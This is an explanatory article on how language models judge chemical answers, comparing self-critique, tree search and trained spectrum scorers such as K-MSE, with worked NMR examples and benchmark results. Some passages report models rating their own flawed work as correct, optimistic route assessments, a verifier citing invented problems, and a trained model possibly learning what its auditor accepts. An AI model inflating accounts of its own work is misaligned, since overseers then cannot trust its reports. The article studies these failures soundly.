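# Language models as judges of their own chemical answers, and trained scorers that guide tree search

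## Chemical structure problems and how answers to them are judged

Structure elucidation means working out how the atoms in an unknown molecule are connected, mostly from spectra, which record how a sample responds to radiation of different frequencies. Chemists do this when they need to identify a compound they have made or isolated, and students practise it on puzzles that take 10 to 15 minutes each. Since 2024, researchers have been giving the same puzzles to large language models.

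In early tests, the models nearly always proposed a chemically possible molecule but seldom the right one. A model that fails at first can try again, but something then has to pick out the good answers. The model can grade its own answers, a second model trained for the purpose can grade them, or a program can test them against fixed rules. Researchers disagree about how useful each method is. The disagreement is unusually concrete in chemistry because a wrong molecule can fit most of the evidence.

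### One small molecule

OpenStax's *Additional Problems*, a set of textbook exercises, includes an unknown compound with a molecular mass of 88. Suppose a chemist also knows its formula, C4H8O2. Four carbons joined by single bonds in an open chain would carry ten hydrogens, and adding two oxygens doesn't change that number. This molecule has eight hydrogens, two fewer, so it has either one ring or one double bond.

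Infrared (IR) spectroscopy comes next. Infrared light makes bonds vibrate, and particular groups of atoms absorb it at characteristic frequencies. The unknown absorbs at 1735 cm⁻¹, which is typical of an ester, a group in which a carbon is double-bonded to one oxygen and single-bonded to a second oxygen that is also bonded to another carbon. That accounts for the double bond, so there is no ring.

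In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), some nuclei in a strong magnetic field absorb radio waves at a frequency that shifts slightly with the atom's surroundings. Chemists give the shift in parts per million (ppm) from a reference compound. The carbon NMR spectrum of the unknown has four signals, at 9.3, 27.6, 51.4 and 174.6 ppm, so its four carbons all have different surroundings. The signal at 174.6 ppm comes from the ester's C=O carbon, and the one at 51.4 ppm comes from a carbon attached to an oxygen. eCampusOntario's *¹³C NMR Spectroscopy* explains that the size of a carbon signal is a poor guide to how many carbons produce it, because some kinds of carbon give weaker signals than others.

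Proton NMR does the same for hydrogen atoms and is richer. The position of a signal depends on what is nearby, and its area is proportional to the number of hydrogens behind it. Signals also split: a hydrogen with *n* hydrogens on the neighbouring carbon usually appears as *n* + 1 closely spaced lines. The unknown has three signals:

- 1.11 ppm, three hydrogens, three lines (a triplet)
- 2.32 ppm, two hydrogens, four lines (a quartet)
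- 3.65 ppm, three hydrogens, one line (a singlet)

The triplet and quartet fit a CH3 next to a CH2, each splitting the other's signal. The singlet is a CH3 with no hydrogens on the adjacent atom, and its high shift puts it beside an oxygen. The only arrangement left is CH3–CH2–C(=O)–O–CH3, methyl propanoate. Brown's *The 1H NMR spectrum of methyl propanoate CH3CH2COOCH3* gives a peak-by-peak assignment that matches this structure.

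A language model writes this answer in SMILES, a text notation. Letters stand for atoms, neighbouring letters are bonded, "=" marks a double bond, parentheses hold a branch, and the reader infers the hydrogens. Methyl propanoate is `CCC(=O)OC`. A pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that bond to close a ring, so benzene is `C1=CC=CC=C1`.

### Right formula, wrong molecule

Now move one oxygen. `CC(=O)OCC` is ethyl acetate, a common solvent. It has the same atoms as methyl propanoate in a different arrangement, which makes the two molecules isomers. Ethyl acetate has the right formula, and it too is an ester, so the infrared band at 1735 cm⁻¹ does little to exclude it. Even the pattern of the proton spectrum is the same. Duckett, Gilbert and Cockett (2015), in *Foundations of Molecular Structure Determination*, work through ethyl acetate from its spectrum, and their values can stand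 beside those of the unknown:

| Proton signal | Methyl propanoate (ppm) | Ethyl acetate (ppm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CH3 next to CH2, triplet | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| CH2, quartet | 2.32 | 4.12 |
| CH3 on its own, singlet | 3.65 | 2.05 |

Only the signal positions distinguish ethyl acetate from methyl propanoate. The CH2 is next to the oxygen in ethyl acetate and next to the C=O carbon in methyl propanoate, and a chemist has to know how that affects its signal. nmr.tips' *Exercise plus Solution Quick overview* makes the same choice with an old rule of thumb that adds up a contribution from each neighbouring group. The rule predicts about 3.83 ppm for the CH2 in ethyl acetate and 2.25 ppm in methyl propanoate, so a measured value of 2.32 ppm strongly favours methyl propanoate. Someone who checked only the formula, the ester group and the splitting would have accepted either molecule.

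The problem is worse in larger molecules, which have many more isomers. *Towards Reasonable Molecular Structure Elucidation from Infrared Spectroscopy with Chemical Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts molecules from infrared spectra. For one branched carboxylic acid, the model without the paper's additional training recognised the acid group but ranked two isomers with different branching above the true molecule. In another experiment, the first answer from a version of the trained system had the right formula for 86.9% of molecules but was the right molecule for only 41.4%. This task is harder than the one above, since infrared spectra reveal little about branching, but the result gives some idea of how often an answer can have the right formula and still be the wrong molecule.

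### The MolPuzzle benchmark

Most of the chemical evidence in this dispute comes from MolPuzzle, a set of puzzles presented in *Can LLMs Solve Molecule Puzzles?* (2024). Guo, Nan and colleagues built it from a textbook for chemistry students. They took spectra from public databases such as PubChem where they could, and simulated others. Some questions test separate skills, such as recognising a functional group in a spectrum, and in another setting the model must produce the entire molecule. Guo and colleagues count 217 molecules, but the version that matters most here has 216. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used that version in *Boosting LLM's Molecular Structure Elucidation with Knowledge Enhanced Tree Search Reasoning* to test K-MSE, a system that adds a trained scorer and a search to an existing language model. The model receives the formula, an image of the infrared spectrum, and the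 carbon and proton NMR data as text, with no solved examples.

The strictest measure is exact match, which requires the proposed molecule to be the true one. Comparing the text directly could reject a correct answer, because the same molecule can be written in different ways. For example, `CCC(=O)OC` and `COC(=O)CC` are the same molecule written from opposite ends. Software therefore converts the strings for the proposed and true molecules to a standard form before comparing them.

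Formula accuracy is looser, and counts an answer as correct if it has the right number of each kind of atom. When Zhuang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason step by step through the 216 puzzles, only 48.6% of its answers had the required formula, even though the question gives it, and 27.8% were the right molecule.

Tanimoto similarity gives partial credit. A program first turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of the structural features it contains. If one molecule has *a* features, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, then

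T = c / (a + b − c).

The denominator is the number of different features found in either molecule, so T runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical fingerprints).

The two esters make a manageable example. Take a very simple fingerprint in which each feature is one non-hydrogen atom together with the atoms directly bonded to it, ignoring hydrogens. Methyl propanoate has six features:

1. a carbon attached to one carbon
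2. a carbon attached to two carbons
3. a carbon attached to a carbon, a double-bonded oxygen and a single-bonded oxygen
4. an oxygen double-bonded to a carbon
5. an oxygen between two carbons
6. a carbon attached to one oxygen

Ethyl acetate has features 1, 3, 4 and 5. Two of its atoms fit feature 1, but the list records only whether a feature is present. It also has one feature that methyl propanoate lacks, a carbon between a carbon and an oxygen. So a = 6, b = 5, c = 4, and T = 4 / (6 + 5 − 4) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

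Fingerprints used in practice are more detailed. The usual Morgan fingerprint describes each atom's surroundings up to two bonds away, including attached hydrogens. Applied to the same two esters, it gives 14 features for each, 7 of them shared, so T drops to 7/21, or 0.33. The MolPuzzle studies also use MACCS fingerprints, which record the presence of patterns from a fixed list, and RDK fingerprints, which encode paths along the bonds. The choice of fingerprint can change the score considerably. GPT-4o's answers in the original MolPuzzle study averaged 0.43 by MACCS and 0.23 by Morgan. A similarity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which fingerprint produced it, and even a molecule with a high score can be one that a chemist would call wrong.

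Scores on the benchmark also depend heavily on how the puzzle is presented. GPT-4o got 1.4% of the molecules exactly right in the original study, while Zhuang and colleagues later measured 27.8%. The original study had models interpret images of the spectra and assemble the molecule fragment by fragment, and Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble with both. Zhuang and colleagues supplied the NMR data as text. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the two studies may also have used different versions of the model. The original study's human score of 66.7% is a rough figure because it comes from six doctoral students in chemistry who each received one complete puzzle.

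MolPuzzle is small, and its molecules are the kind found in textbooks. *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark of 530 molecules from recent research papers. It uses experimental data, and the model must request each measurement. Of the twelve models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best identified about half of the molecules.

### Proposing, judging and deciding what to try next

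*Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a system that makes several attempts at a puzzle into generation, evaluation and control. In a chemical structure problem, generation means proposing a molecule, evaluation means judging it, and control means deciding whether to stop, revise the proposal or go back to another one. One language model can do all three, but a model that proposes molecules well may not judge them well.

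Self-critique requires the fewest resources of any way to judge an answer. The model writes an assessment of its own answer without outside information. In self-refinement, the model then uses the critique to rewrite the answer, and repeats the cycle.

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, has the model solve the same problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. It then selects the most frequent answer without assessing any answer individually. This works well when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ from each other, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. If five of eight attempts give ethyl acetate and three give methyl propanoate, voting returns ethyl acetate, even if the spectrum matches methyl propanoate.

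The other methods use a verifier, meaning anything that assesses a proposed answer, which can be a language model, a trained scorer or an ordinary program. Researchers call a verifier a reward model when its score guides a search or the training of a model. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, here a molecule, while a process reward model scores the steps leading to it. For example, a good process reward model would give a low score to the claim "the signal at 2.32 ppm is a CH2 next to oxygen" before the language model had written any SMILES. Scoring steps can catch an error early, but it requires reasoning that divides into steps and a scorer that can tell good steps from bad. K-MSE scores whole molecules instead.

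Once a system can score answers, it can run a tree search, in which each answer or partial answer can branch into several others. K-MSE uses a common form called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats four stages. For example, a model's first answer to the puzzle above might be butanoic acid, `CCCC(=O)O`, another isomer with the formula C4H8O2.

In the first stage, selection, the program picks an existing answer to work on, preferring those with high values but giving extra weight to those it has seldom tried. At the start, the only answer is butanoic acid. In expansion, the language model produces a new answer from the selected one, perhaps by criticising and rewriting it. Suppose it proposes ethyl acetate. In evaluation, a verifier scores the new molecule. In backpropagation, the program passes that score back up the tree, updating the value of each answer that led to the new one.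 If ethyl acetate scores well, butanoic acid rises in value too, because it led to a good answer. The program then repeats the cycle. It may build on ethyl acetate or return to butanoic acid and try a different revision, and one of those branches may reach methyl propanoate.

If the verifier in the evaluation stage scores all three isomers alike, the search has no basis for preferring one branch to another, or for choosing methyl propanoate at the end. Telling the two esters apart requires knowing where a CH2 beside an oxygen absorbs. A general language model may have learned this from textbooks, but it may not apply it when it reads its own answer. A smaller model could learn it from thousands of molecules paired with their spectra. A programmer could also write it as a rule, much as the additive estimate does. Plaat and colleagues sort evaluation methods in a similar way, into self-assessment,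 external models and external programs. The positions disagree about where the knowledge needed to judge a chemical answer should come from.

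## The case for letting a language model judge its own answers

The easiest place to look for that knowledge is the model that proposed the answer. If the model has learned where a CH2 beside an oxygen absorbs but didn't use this when it proposed ethyl acetate, it might do so when asked to check the answer.

### Why judging may be easier than answering

Many problems are harder to solve than to check. Finding the factors of 4,757 takes many trial divisions, but checking the answer 67 × 71 takes one multiplication. Structure puzzles are somewhat similar. To produce methyl propanoate, a model must find the arrangement of atoms that fits every signal and then write it correctly in SMILES, but it can reject ethyl acetate because of a single contradictory signal, the quartet at 2.32 ppm.

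In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) argue that language models analyse reactions and strategies well but struggle to write valid structures. They conclude that the model should judge candidates and conventional software should generate them.

A trained scorer also needs examples of good and bad answers for each new task, whereas a general language model can switch from judging molecules to judging proofs or computer programs once someone rewrites its instructions. The language model also gives its verdict in words. For ethyl acetate, a score of 0.4 indicates that something is wrong, but a comment that 2.32 ppm is too low for a CH2 attached to oxygen identifies which part of the molecule to change.

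Checking a molecule against a spectrum is less reliable than checking a factorisation, though. Anyone who can multiply correctly will catch a false factorisation, but a model has to predict the molecule's shifts from what it has learned. If it proposed ethyl acetate because it had the shifts wrong, it may make the same mistake when it checks. It can reject a molecule after finding one contradiction, but it has to check every signal before it can safely accept one. So judging may be easier than answering for some tasks and models but not for others, and only experiments can show which.

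### From self-refinement to tree search

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic self-refinement loop, in which a single model criticises and rewrites its own answer up to four times, stopping early if it finds nothing more to change. The method needs no training, only instructions and a few worked examples. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the refined answers beat the same models' first answers by about 20 percentage points on average.

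That average covers very different results. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 when it wrote replies in a conversation, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on mathematical word problems. Mathematics gained so little because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Almost any conversational reply can be made more helpful, so a critic that always suggests something will usually do some good. With a mathematical answer, the critic has to tell whether it is right or wrong. Structure elucidation is closer to mathematics in this respect. Later experiments on reasoning problems found that self-correction can even replace right answers with wrong ones.

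Also in 2023, Yao, Yu and colleagues had the model judge its answers before it had finished them. One example in their *Tree of Thoughts* is the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first operations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model then rates whether each set of remaining numbers can make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five best sets. After two more rounds, one branch may reach (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

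GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 such puzzles when it reasoned step by step in a single attempt, and 74% with the tree. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because GPT-4 reached only 49% even when Yao and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any one of 100 ordinary attempts was right. The model's ratings helped guide the search. But partial solutions to these puzzles are easy to judge. With two or three small numbers left, the model can often tell whether 24 is in reach by trying a few sums, and a short program could check this perfectly, whereas there is no such test for a half-built molecule.

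Zhang, Huang and colleagues combined the two ideas a year later in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions* (2024), usually called MCT Self-Refine. Each node of the tree is a whole answer, and each branch is a round of criticism and rewriting. The model that wrote the new version also gives it a reward between −100 and 100. Language models tend to score answers too high, so the model is instructed to mark strictly, and the program reduces scores above 95.

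The model scores each answer several times, and the program combines the rewards *R* into a value *Q*:

Q = ½ (lowest R + average R).

The program gives the lowest score extra weight so that one overly high score does not by itself give an answer a high value. If ethyl acetate received scores of 40, 60 and 80, the average would be 60 and its value would be ½ (40 + 60) = 50. In backpropagation, the program resets an earlier answer's value to the mean of that value and its best successor's. If ethyl acetate led to methyl propanoate with a value of 90, ethyl acetate's value would rise from 50 to 70, and the search would be more likely to return to it.

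Eight rounds of search raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 74.1% to 96.7% on grade-school word problems and from 24.4% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 2.4% to 11.8%. The system did not need a second model or new training data.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey later methods in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and find that many systems train a dedicated evaluator instead of relying on self-scoring. LLaMA-Berry, for example, from some of the same researchers as MCT Self-Refine, keeps the tree of whole answers but replaces the model's own marks with a trained model that compares answers in pairs. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where there is a reliable way to check a finished answer, such as a numerical checker in mathematics or a set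 of tests in programming.

### Scoring synthesis routes against a strategy

The best chemical evidence for language models as judges concerns making molecules rather than identifying them. In retrosynthesis, a chemist works backwards from a target molecule, one reaction at a time, until every ingredient can be bought. Conventional software can generate many such routes, but it is poor at following a preference such as "form the imidazole ring early".

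Bran and colleagues generated the routes with AiZynthFinder, an established program. They gave a language model each route as text, including the SMILES of every intermediate, along with the chemist's request. The model discussed the reactions, explained how well the route met the request and scored it, and the system used the scores to rank and filter the routes. In one example, the model identified the fourth step as forming the imidazole ring, described this as fairly early, and scored the route 9 out of 10.

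To test the scores, the researchers wrote a small script for each of 13 requests. When the request is to form a ring early, the script finds the reaction that forms the ring, gives more credit the earlier it comes, and gives the lowest score if it never happens. The researchers then measured how closely the model's scores followed the script's. This makes the test objective but limits it to what a script can detect, which doesn't include whether the route would work in the lab.

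Model size strongly affected performance. GPT-4o mini did no better than random choice, even on short routes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the test, did best. Longer routes were harder to judge. On the most complex target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pick out suitable routes with any success, and it was still far from reliable. The models grouped reactions together instead of examining each one, or lost track of where a reaction stood in the route. Bran and colleagues also found that the models' assessments of the hardest routes tended to be short, oversimplified and optimistic.

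A second experiment asked for finer judgements. A reaction mechanism describes a reaction as a series of small movements of electrons. For each step in 12 known mechanisms, the researchers offered the correct move and five alternatives, and the model scored each from 0 to 10. They counted a success only when the correct move scored higher than all the others. Weighting the reported results by the number of steps in each mechanism gives the following averages:

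| Model | Correct move rated highest, all 82 steps | On the reaction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found hardest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% |

The best model clearly had some chemical knowledge that the smallest lacked, but errors accumulate over the steps of a mechanism. If a program always took the top-rated move and the mistakes were independent, a judge that was right 76% of the time would complete an eight-step mechanism without error about one time in nine. A search that can go back and try another branch would do better. The test was also lenient in one respect, because it always gave the model the correct earlier moves, never the results of its own mistakes.

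These results support the claim that a large general model can judge chemistry without special training. They support self-judgement less directly, because the software generated the routes and the language model only evaluated them. A model judging its own route would have the same gaps in knowledge that affected the route.

### A model that criticises its own routes

*Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), built at the same Swiss university, EPFL, comes closer to that situation because the language model plans the route itself. The model describes each backward step in words, a search tool finds matching reactions in a library of 40,000, and the model picks one. The model therefore doesn't have to write reaction formulas, which it does badly. After the first plan, it criticises the individual reactions, suggests improvements and plans again with that feedback, making three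 attempts in all. A Monte Carlo tree search then tries similar reactions around each plan.

Written criticism has an advantage over a numerical score because each comment can lead to a particular change. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned to attach an amine to a molecule by displacing a bromine atom, then carry out two palladium-catalysed couplings. On review it found three problems. The amine might react twice, the unprotected amine might poison the palladium, and one of the couplings used a molecule with two bromines, so the wrong one might react. In response, its second plan used a different reaction to make the amine, protected the amine, and swapped the reactive groups on the two coupling partners.

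A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised its feasibility score for the route from 5 to 10 out of 10. That score deserves some caution because Nguyen and colleagues scored every route three times and kept the highest mark. They did this because Gemini sometimes misread the reactions and marked good routes down. They call this an optimistic setting, and it protects against unfairly low scores but not undeserved high ones.

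The retries also raised the share of problems solved. On 190 difficult targets, Claude solved 47% with one plan and 62% with three, while Gemini went from 51% to 69%. Adding the tree search took both to about 74%. Three attempts would help even a model that didn't criticise its plans, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the criticism. A target also counts as solved whenever its route ends in materials on sale, even if some of the reactions don't work.

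Nguyen and colleagues ran two further tests in which the system had to meet a chemist's request. In the first, Gemini's first route met the request for 24 of 27 combinations of a target and a strategy. AiZynthFinder, which did not see the request, met it by chance for 15. In the second, the route had to start from a specified material. Tango\*, a specialised search program with a scoring function designed for this task, managed this for all 20 targets. Gemini, a general model with no such preparation, managed it for 19, and AiZynthFinder for 1.

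### ReTRACE and its audit

*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines newer models with more chemistry software. Five specialised prediction programs suggest reactions, and other tools check that structures are valid and look up which materials are on sale. A scoring program rates each complete route for feasibility, cost and environmental impact. The language model coordinates these tools, chooses between suggestions, works out why a route scored badly, and revises it.

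The researchers did not think it enough for a route to end in purchasable materials, so they devised a measure called Audit@k. A target counts as solved if at least one of the system's top *k* routes passes an audit, which runs as follows:

1. A program checks that the structures are readable and that the route produces the target. It also notes any unexplained change in the number of carbon atoms or the size of a ring.
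2. Claude Opus 5 reads the route one reaction at a time and passes or fails each reaction, with reasons.
3. If any reaction fails, the same model starts afresh with the opposite task, and argues that the failed reactions could work. The route passes only if this defence succeeds.

With GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model, as coordinator, the first route passed for 97.9% of the same kind of difficult targets that Synthelite faced. The figure was 73.7% for Retro\*, a conventional search program with a trained scoring function, and 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier general model.

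The coordinators relied on route scores as well as their own judgement. When Xie and colleagues took the scores away from Claude Opus 4.8, its first route passed 17.9 percentage points less often. It was about as likely to have a good route somewhere in its top ten, but was worse at recognising which one to put first. More reasoning did not fix this sort of problem either, as GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, and usually slightly worse, with the largest allowance for reasoning and search than with the standard one.

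GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 1,250 routes for these targets, and 497 of them failed the audit. In 22.9% of the failures, carbon atoms appeared or vanished with no reagent to account for them. Finding such errors takes careful counting more than chemical insight, but the coordinating model had missed these.

### Training a model to check its own work

If a model judges its own work poorly, one option is to train it to judge better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the verifier first, on proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof before grading it. A further check tested whether those problems were real, because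 the verifier could otherwise give the right grade while citing invented problems.

The verifier's grades then became the reward for training the model that wrote the proofs. Part of that model's reward also depended on how accurately it assessed its own work, so it received a higher reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming success. As the proofs became harder to judge, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined verdicts as new training data. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

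This is strong evidence that models can learn to judge their own reasoning. But the training process began with expert grades for a particular kind of problem, so it loses one of the original attractions of self-judgement. After training, the main difference from a trained scorer is that the judge is part of the model that answers instead of a separate model.

Small models find it harder to judge answers. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found in *T1* that they struggled to verify arithmetic and facts even after training on the judgements of larger models. The paper's method has the model write a short program to check a calculation, so the model has to identify the calculation but not do it. Answers that fail the check are discarded, and a reward model judges the rest. With this help and many attempts per problem, a Llama model with one billion parameters beat one with eight billion on competition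 mathematics.

The same question came up in chemistry when Xie and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to coordinate ReTRACE. Before training, its first route passed the audit for 11 of 40 test targets. They first taught it to criticise proposed reactions, using 819 examples. The model learned to criticise flawed reactions correctly, but it did not reliably learn to act on those criticisms and sometimes put the same reactions in its final route.

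The next stage therefore trained the model on 167 complete planning sessions by GPT-6 Astra, whose routes had all passed an audit. After this stage, 17 of the model's 40 first routes passed, but it finished fewer routes than before. A last round of training, on 26 of its own best sessions, raised the number of passing first routes to 23, and the model finished every route. Copying the GPT-6 Astra sessions without the training in criticism or the later refinements produced 14 passing first routes.

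The rise from 11 to 23 therefore came from training on selected examples, and does not show what an untrained model gains by reviewing its work. The same kind of audit was used to select the training routes and grade the final ones, so the model may have improved partly by learning what the auditing model accepts. The test targets were not among the training targets, which rules out simple memorisation. Chemically impossible steps fell from 27 to 7 across the 40 routes, but invented changes to the carbon skeleton fell only from 14 to 12.

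### What chemists and laboratories say

All these results rely on judgements by scripts or other models, so it matters whether chemists agree. The final version of Bran and colleagues' work appeared in the journal *Matter* in April 2026, and the system is now called Synthegy. EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports a double-blind study with 36 chemists, which was not in the first preprint. Their 368 valid evaluations matched the system's assessments 71.2% of the time on average.

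This level of agreement is moderately encouraging but hard to interpret alone. EPFL doesn't report how often guessing would match the chemists, which would be half the time if they were choosing between two routes. It also doesn't report how often the chemists agreed with one another, and a judge can hardly be expected to match them more closely than they match each other.

The choice of experts can considerably change how well a model's scores match expert judgment, and even which model appears to be the better judge. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores for procedures for making materials with those of experts. Scores from the August version had a correlation of 0.80 with the consensus of the three most confident experts, but 0.61 with that of all eight. For the November version, the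 correlations were 0.63 and 0.75.

ReTRACE's audit agreed with a researcher trained in synthetic chemistry on 57 of 59 routes, a much higher rate. But the researcher could see the model's verdict and reasons while deciding, and may well have been swayed by them. The routes also covered only six targets. A blind review by several chemists would be a better test, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

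Even perfect agreement would not show that the reactions work. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, treat new experiments and benchmark success as different levels of evidence, and don't accept a fluent explanation as proof that a model understands a mechanism. Some system builders are also cautious about what reviewing a route on paper can settle. *Rachel* (2026), which describes a general language model that directs and revises routes, includes a scoring sheet whose final question is whether a route deserves review by a human chemist.

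Xie and colleagues tested two of ReTRACE's proposed routes in the laboratory. Chemists revised both routes first, then made the target molecules and confirmed their structures. In one route, an unprotected acid group would have competed in a later reaction, and an important coupling came so late that the crowded molecule would have reacted poorly. The chemists protected the acid and moved the coupling to the start. The other route needed smaller changes, mainly a protected starting material and different experimental details. Both revised routes kept the model's main idea, but it took people with laboratory experience to notice the problems.

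## The case for a trained scorer: the K-MSE system for identifying molecules

The chemists who revised ReTRACE's routes found problems that the language model had missed in its own work. Zhuang and colleagues say this weakness is especially serious in structure elucidation, because language models lack some of the knowledge needed to check a molecule against its spectra. Their system, K-MSE, leaves the language model unchanged and adds that knowledge mainly through a small scorer trained on molecules and their spectra.

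The language model needs no retraining, so a chemist can attach K-MSE to a new model as soon as it comes out. But K-MSE can only choose among molecules that the language model proposes.

### Benzene in place of thiophene

Zhuang and colleagues trace the errors to two weaknesses in language models. The models handle common pieces of molecules well but often misidentify rarer ones, and they can't evaluate how well a proposed molecule fits its spectra.

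The K-MSE paper's example of a rarer piece is thiophene, a ring of four carbon atoms and one sulfur atom. Thiophene and benzene are both aromatic, meaning some of their electrons spread around the whole ring and stabilize it, and their carbons give signals in the same region of a carbon NMR spectrum. The spectrum had four such signals, at 127.5, 127.8, 134.2 and 144.6 ppm, and the data listed one carbon for each. The language model correctly reported four aromatic carbons but concluded that they came from a benzene ring, which has six.

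A benzene ring with one group attached often gives four carbon signals too, because it has two pairs of carbons with identical surroundings. That may be why the model mentioned benzene. But two of those four signals would each come from two carbons, and here every signal came from one.

When the researchers added a short description of thiophene to the question, the model identified the ring correctly. The description came from K-MSE's knowledge base, which covers 593 common molecular fragments. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from facts that a program had computed, such as the size of each ring and the atoms in it. Its instructions for this fragment didn't include the word "thiophene", but it supplied the name. So even a small model had learned what thiophene is, and at least part of the difficulty was using that knowledge at the right moment.

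In the researchers' example of poor evaluation, a language model gave a proposed molecule a reward of 0.4 on the grounds that it lacked a necessary C=O group. The trained scorer gave the same molecule 0.9, which the researchers present as accurate. A search that relied on the lower score could have abandoned a good answer.

### Turning molecules and spectra into comparable numbers

A program can't directly measure how similar a molecule is to a list of NMR signals, so K-MSE's scorer converts each into an embedding of 256 numbers. It uses one network for molecules and another for spectra, and training adjusts both so that a molecule and its own spectrum get similar embeddings.

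The molecule network uses two descriptions of the proposed structure. One is a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A graph neural network gives each atom starting numbers and updates them five times, each time using the numbers of the atoms bonded to it. After the last update, each atom's numbers can reflect everything within five bonds. In methyl propanoate, that is enough to record that the CH2 is next to the C=O carbon and that the lone CH3 is next to an oxygen. The other description joins the Morgan, MACCS and RDK fingerprints into one list of 2,215 entries. Further layers merge the two descriptions into the final embedding.

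The spectrum network starts from NMR data in text form. For propanoic anhydride, `CCC(=O)OC(=O)CC`, one of the molecules in MolPuzzle, the data are:

- Carbon: 9.1, 27.8 and 170.5 ppm, with two carbons for each signal
- Proton: 1.06 ppm, six hydrogens, triplet, 7.3 Hz
- Proton: 2.50 ppm, four hydrogens, quartet, 7.3 Hz

The number of carbons is a helpful clue that a real spectrum doesn't reliably give, because the size of a carbon signal is a poor guide to that number. The figure in hertz is the coupling constant, the spacing between the lines of a split signal. Hydrogens that split each other's signals show the same spacing, so the matching 7.3 Hz suggests that the CH3 and CH2 groups are neighbours.

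The network represents each carbon by its shift, and each hydrogen by its shift, splitting pattern and coupling constant added together. A tiny two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind language models, then processes all the atoms at once, so it can use combinations of signals as clues. Each possible shift is a separate symbol with no built-in order, so the network has to learn from examples that 2.32 ppm is close to 2.33 ppm and far from 4.12 ppm. The difference between 2.32 and 4.12 ppm distinguishes methyl propanoate from ethyl acetate.

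The reward for a proposed molecule is the cosine similarity between its embedding *m* and the spectrum's embedding *s*:

reward = (m · s) / (|m| |s|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, a spectrum at (3, 4) and a molecule at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a molecule at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The highest value is 1, for lists that point in the same direction. *MAST* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward to steer a model that builds molecules by gradually removing noise.

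K-MSE's scorer receives neither the infrared spectrum nor the molecular formula. The NMR data give it a rough count of carbons and hydrogens, because each contributes an item, but it has to infer the oxygens, nitrogens and sulfurs from their effects on nearby atoms. Only the language model uses the infrared spectrum, so the band at 1735 cm⁻¹ that identified an ester in the textbook puzzle can't affect the score.

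### Learning from matched and mismatched pairs

Zhuang and colleagues trained the scorer on 9,000 molecules from ZINC, a public database of compounds. They used simulated carbon and proton spectra, which may differ from measured ones. They made 100 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on another 200 molecules.

No chemist had to grade answers to train the scorer. A molecule with its own spectrum is a matched pair, and swapping in any other spectrum creates a mismatched pair that serves as a bad example. This weakens one objection to trained scorers, that each new task requires a collection of good and bad answers, but training still requires thousands of molecules with their spectra.

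The training method is contrastive learning, in the form that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed for images. Their network learned to pick out two altered versions of the same photograph from a large batch of others. K-MSE's scorer does the same with a molecule and its spectrum. If *p* is the similarity of the matched pair and each *w* is the similarity of a mismatched pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

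L = −log [ exp(p/τ) / ( exp(p/τ) + Σ exp(w/τ) ) ].

The sum covers every mismatched pair in the batch that includes either this molecule or this spectrum. As the matched pair's score rises further above the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss *L* approaches 0. The formula in the K-MSE paper omits the logarithm and leaves the matched pair out of the denominator. These are probably mistakes, since Zhuang and colleagues say they use Chen and colleagues' loss, which includes both.

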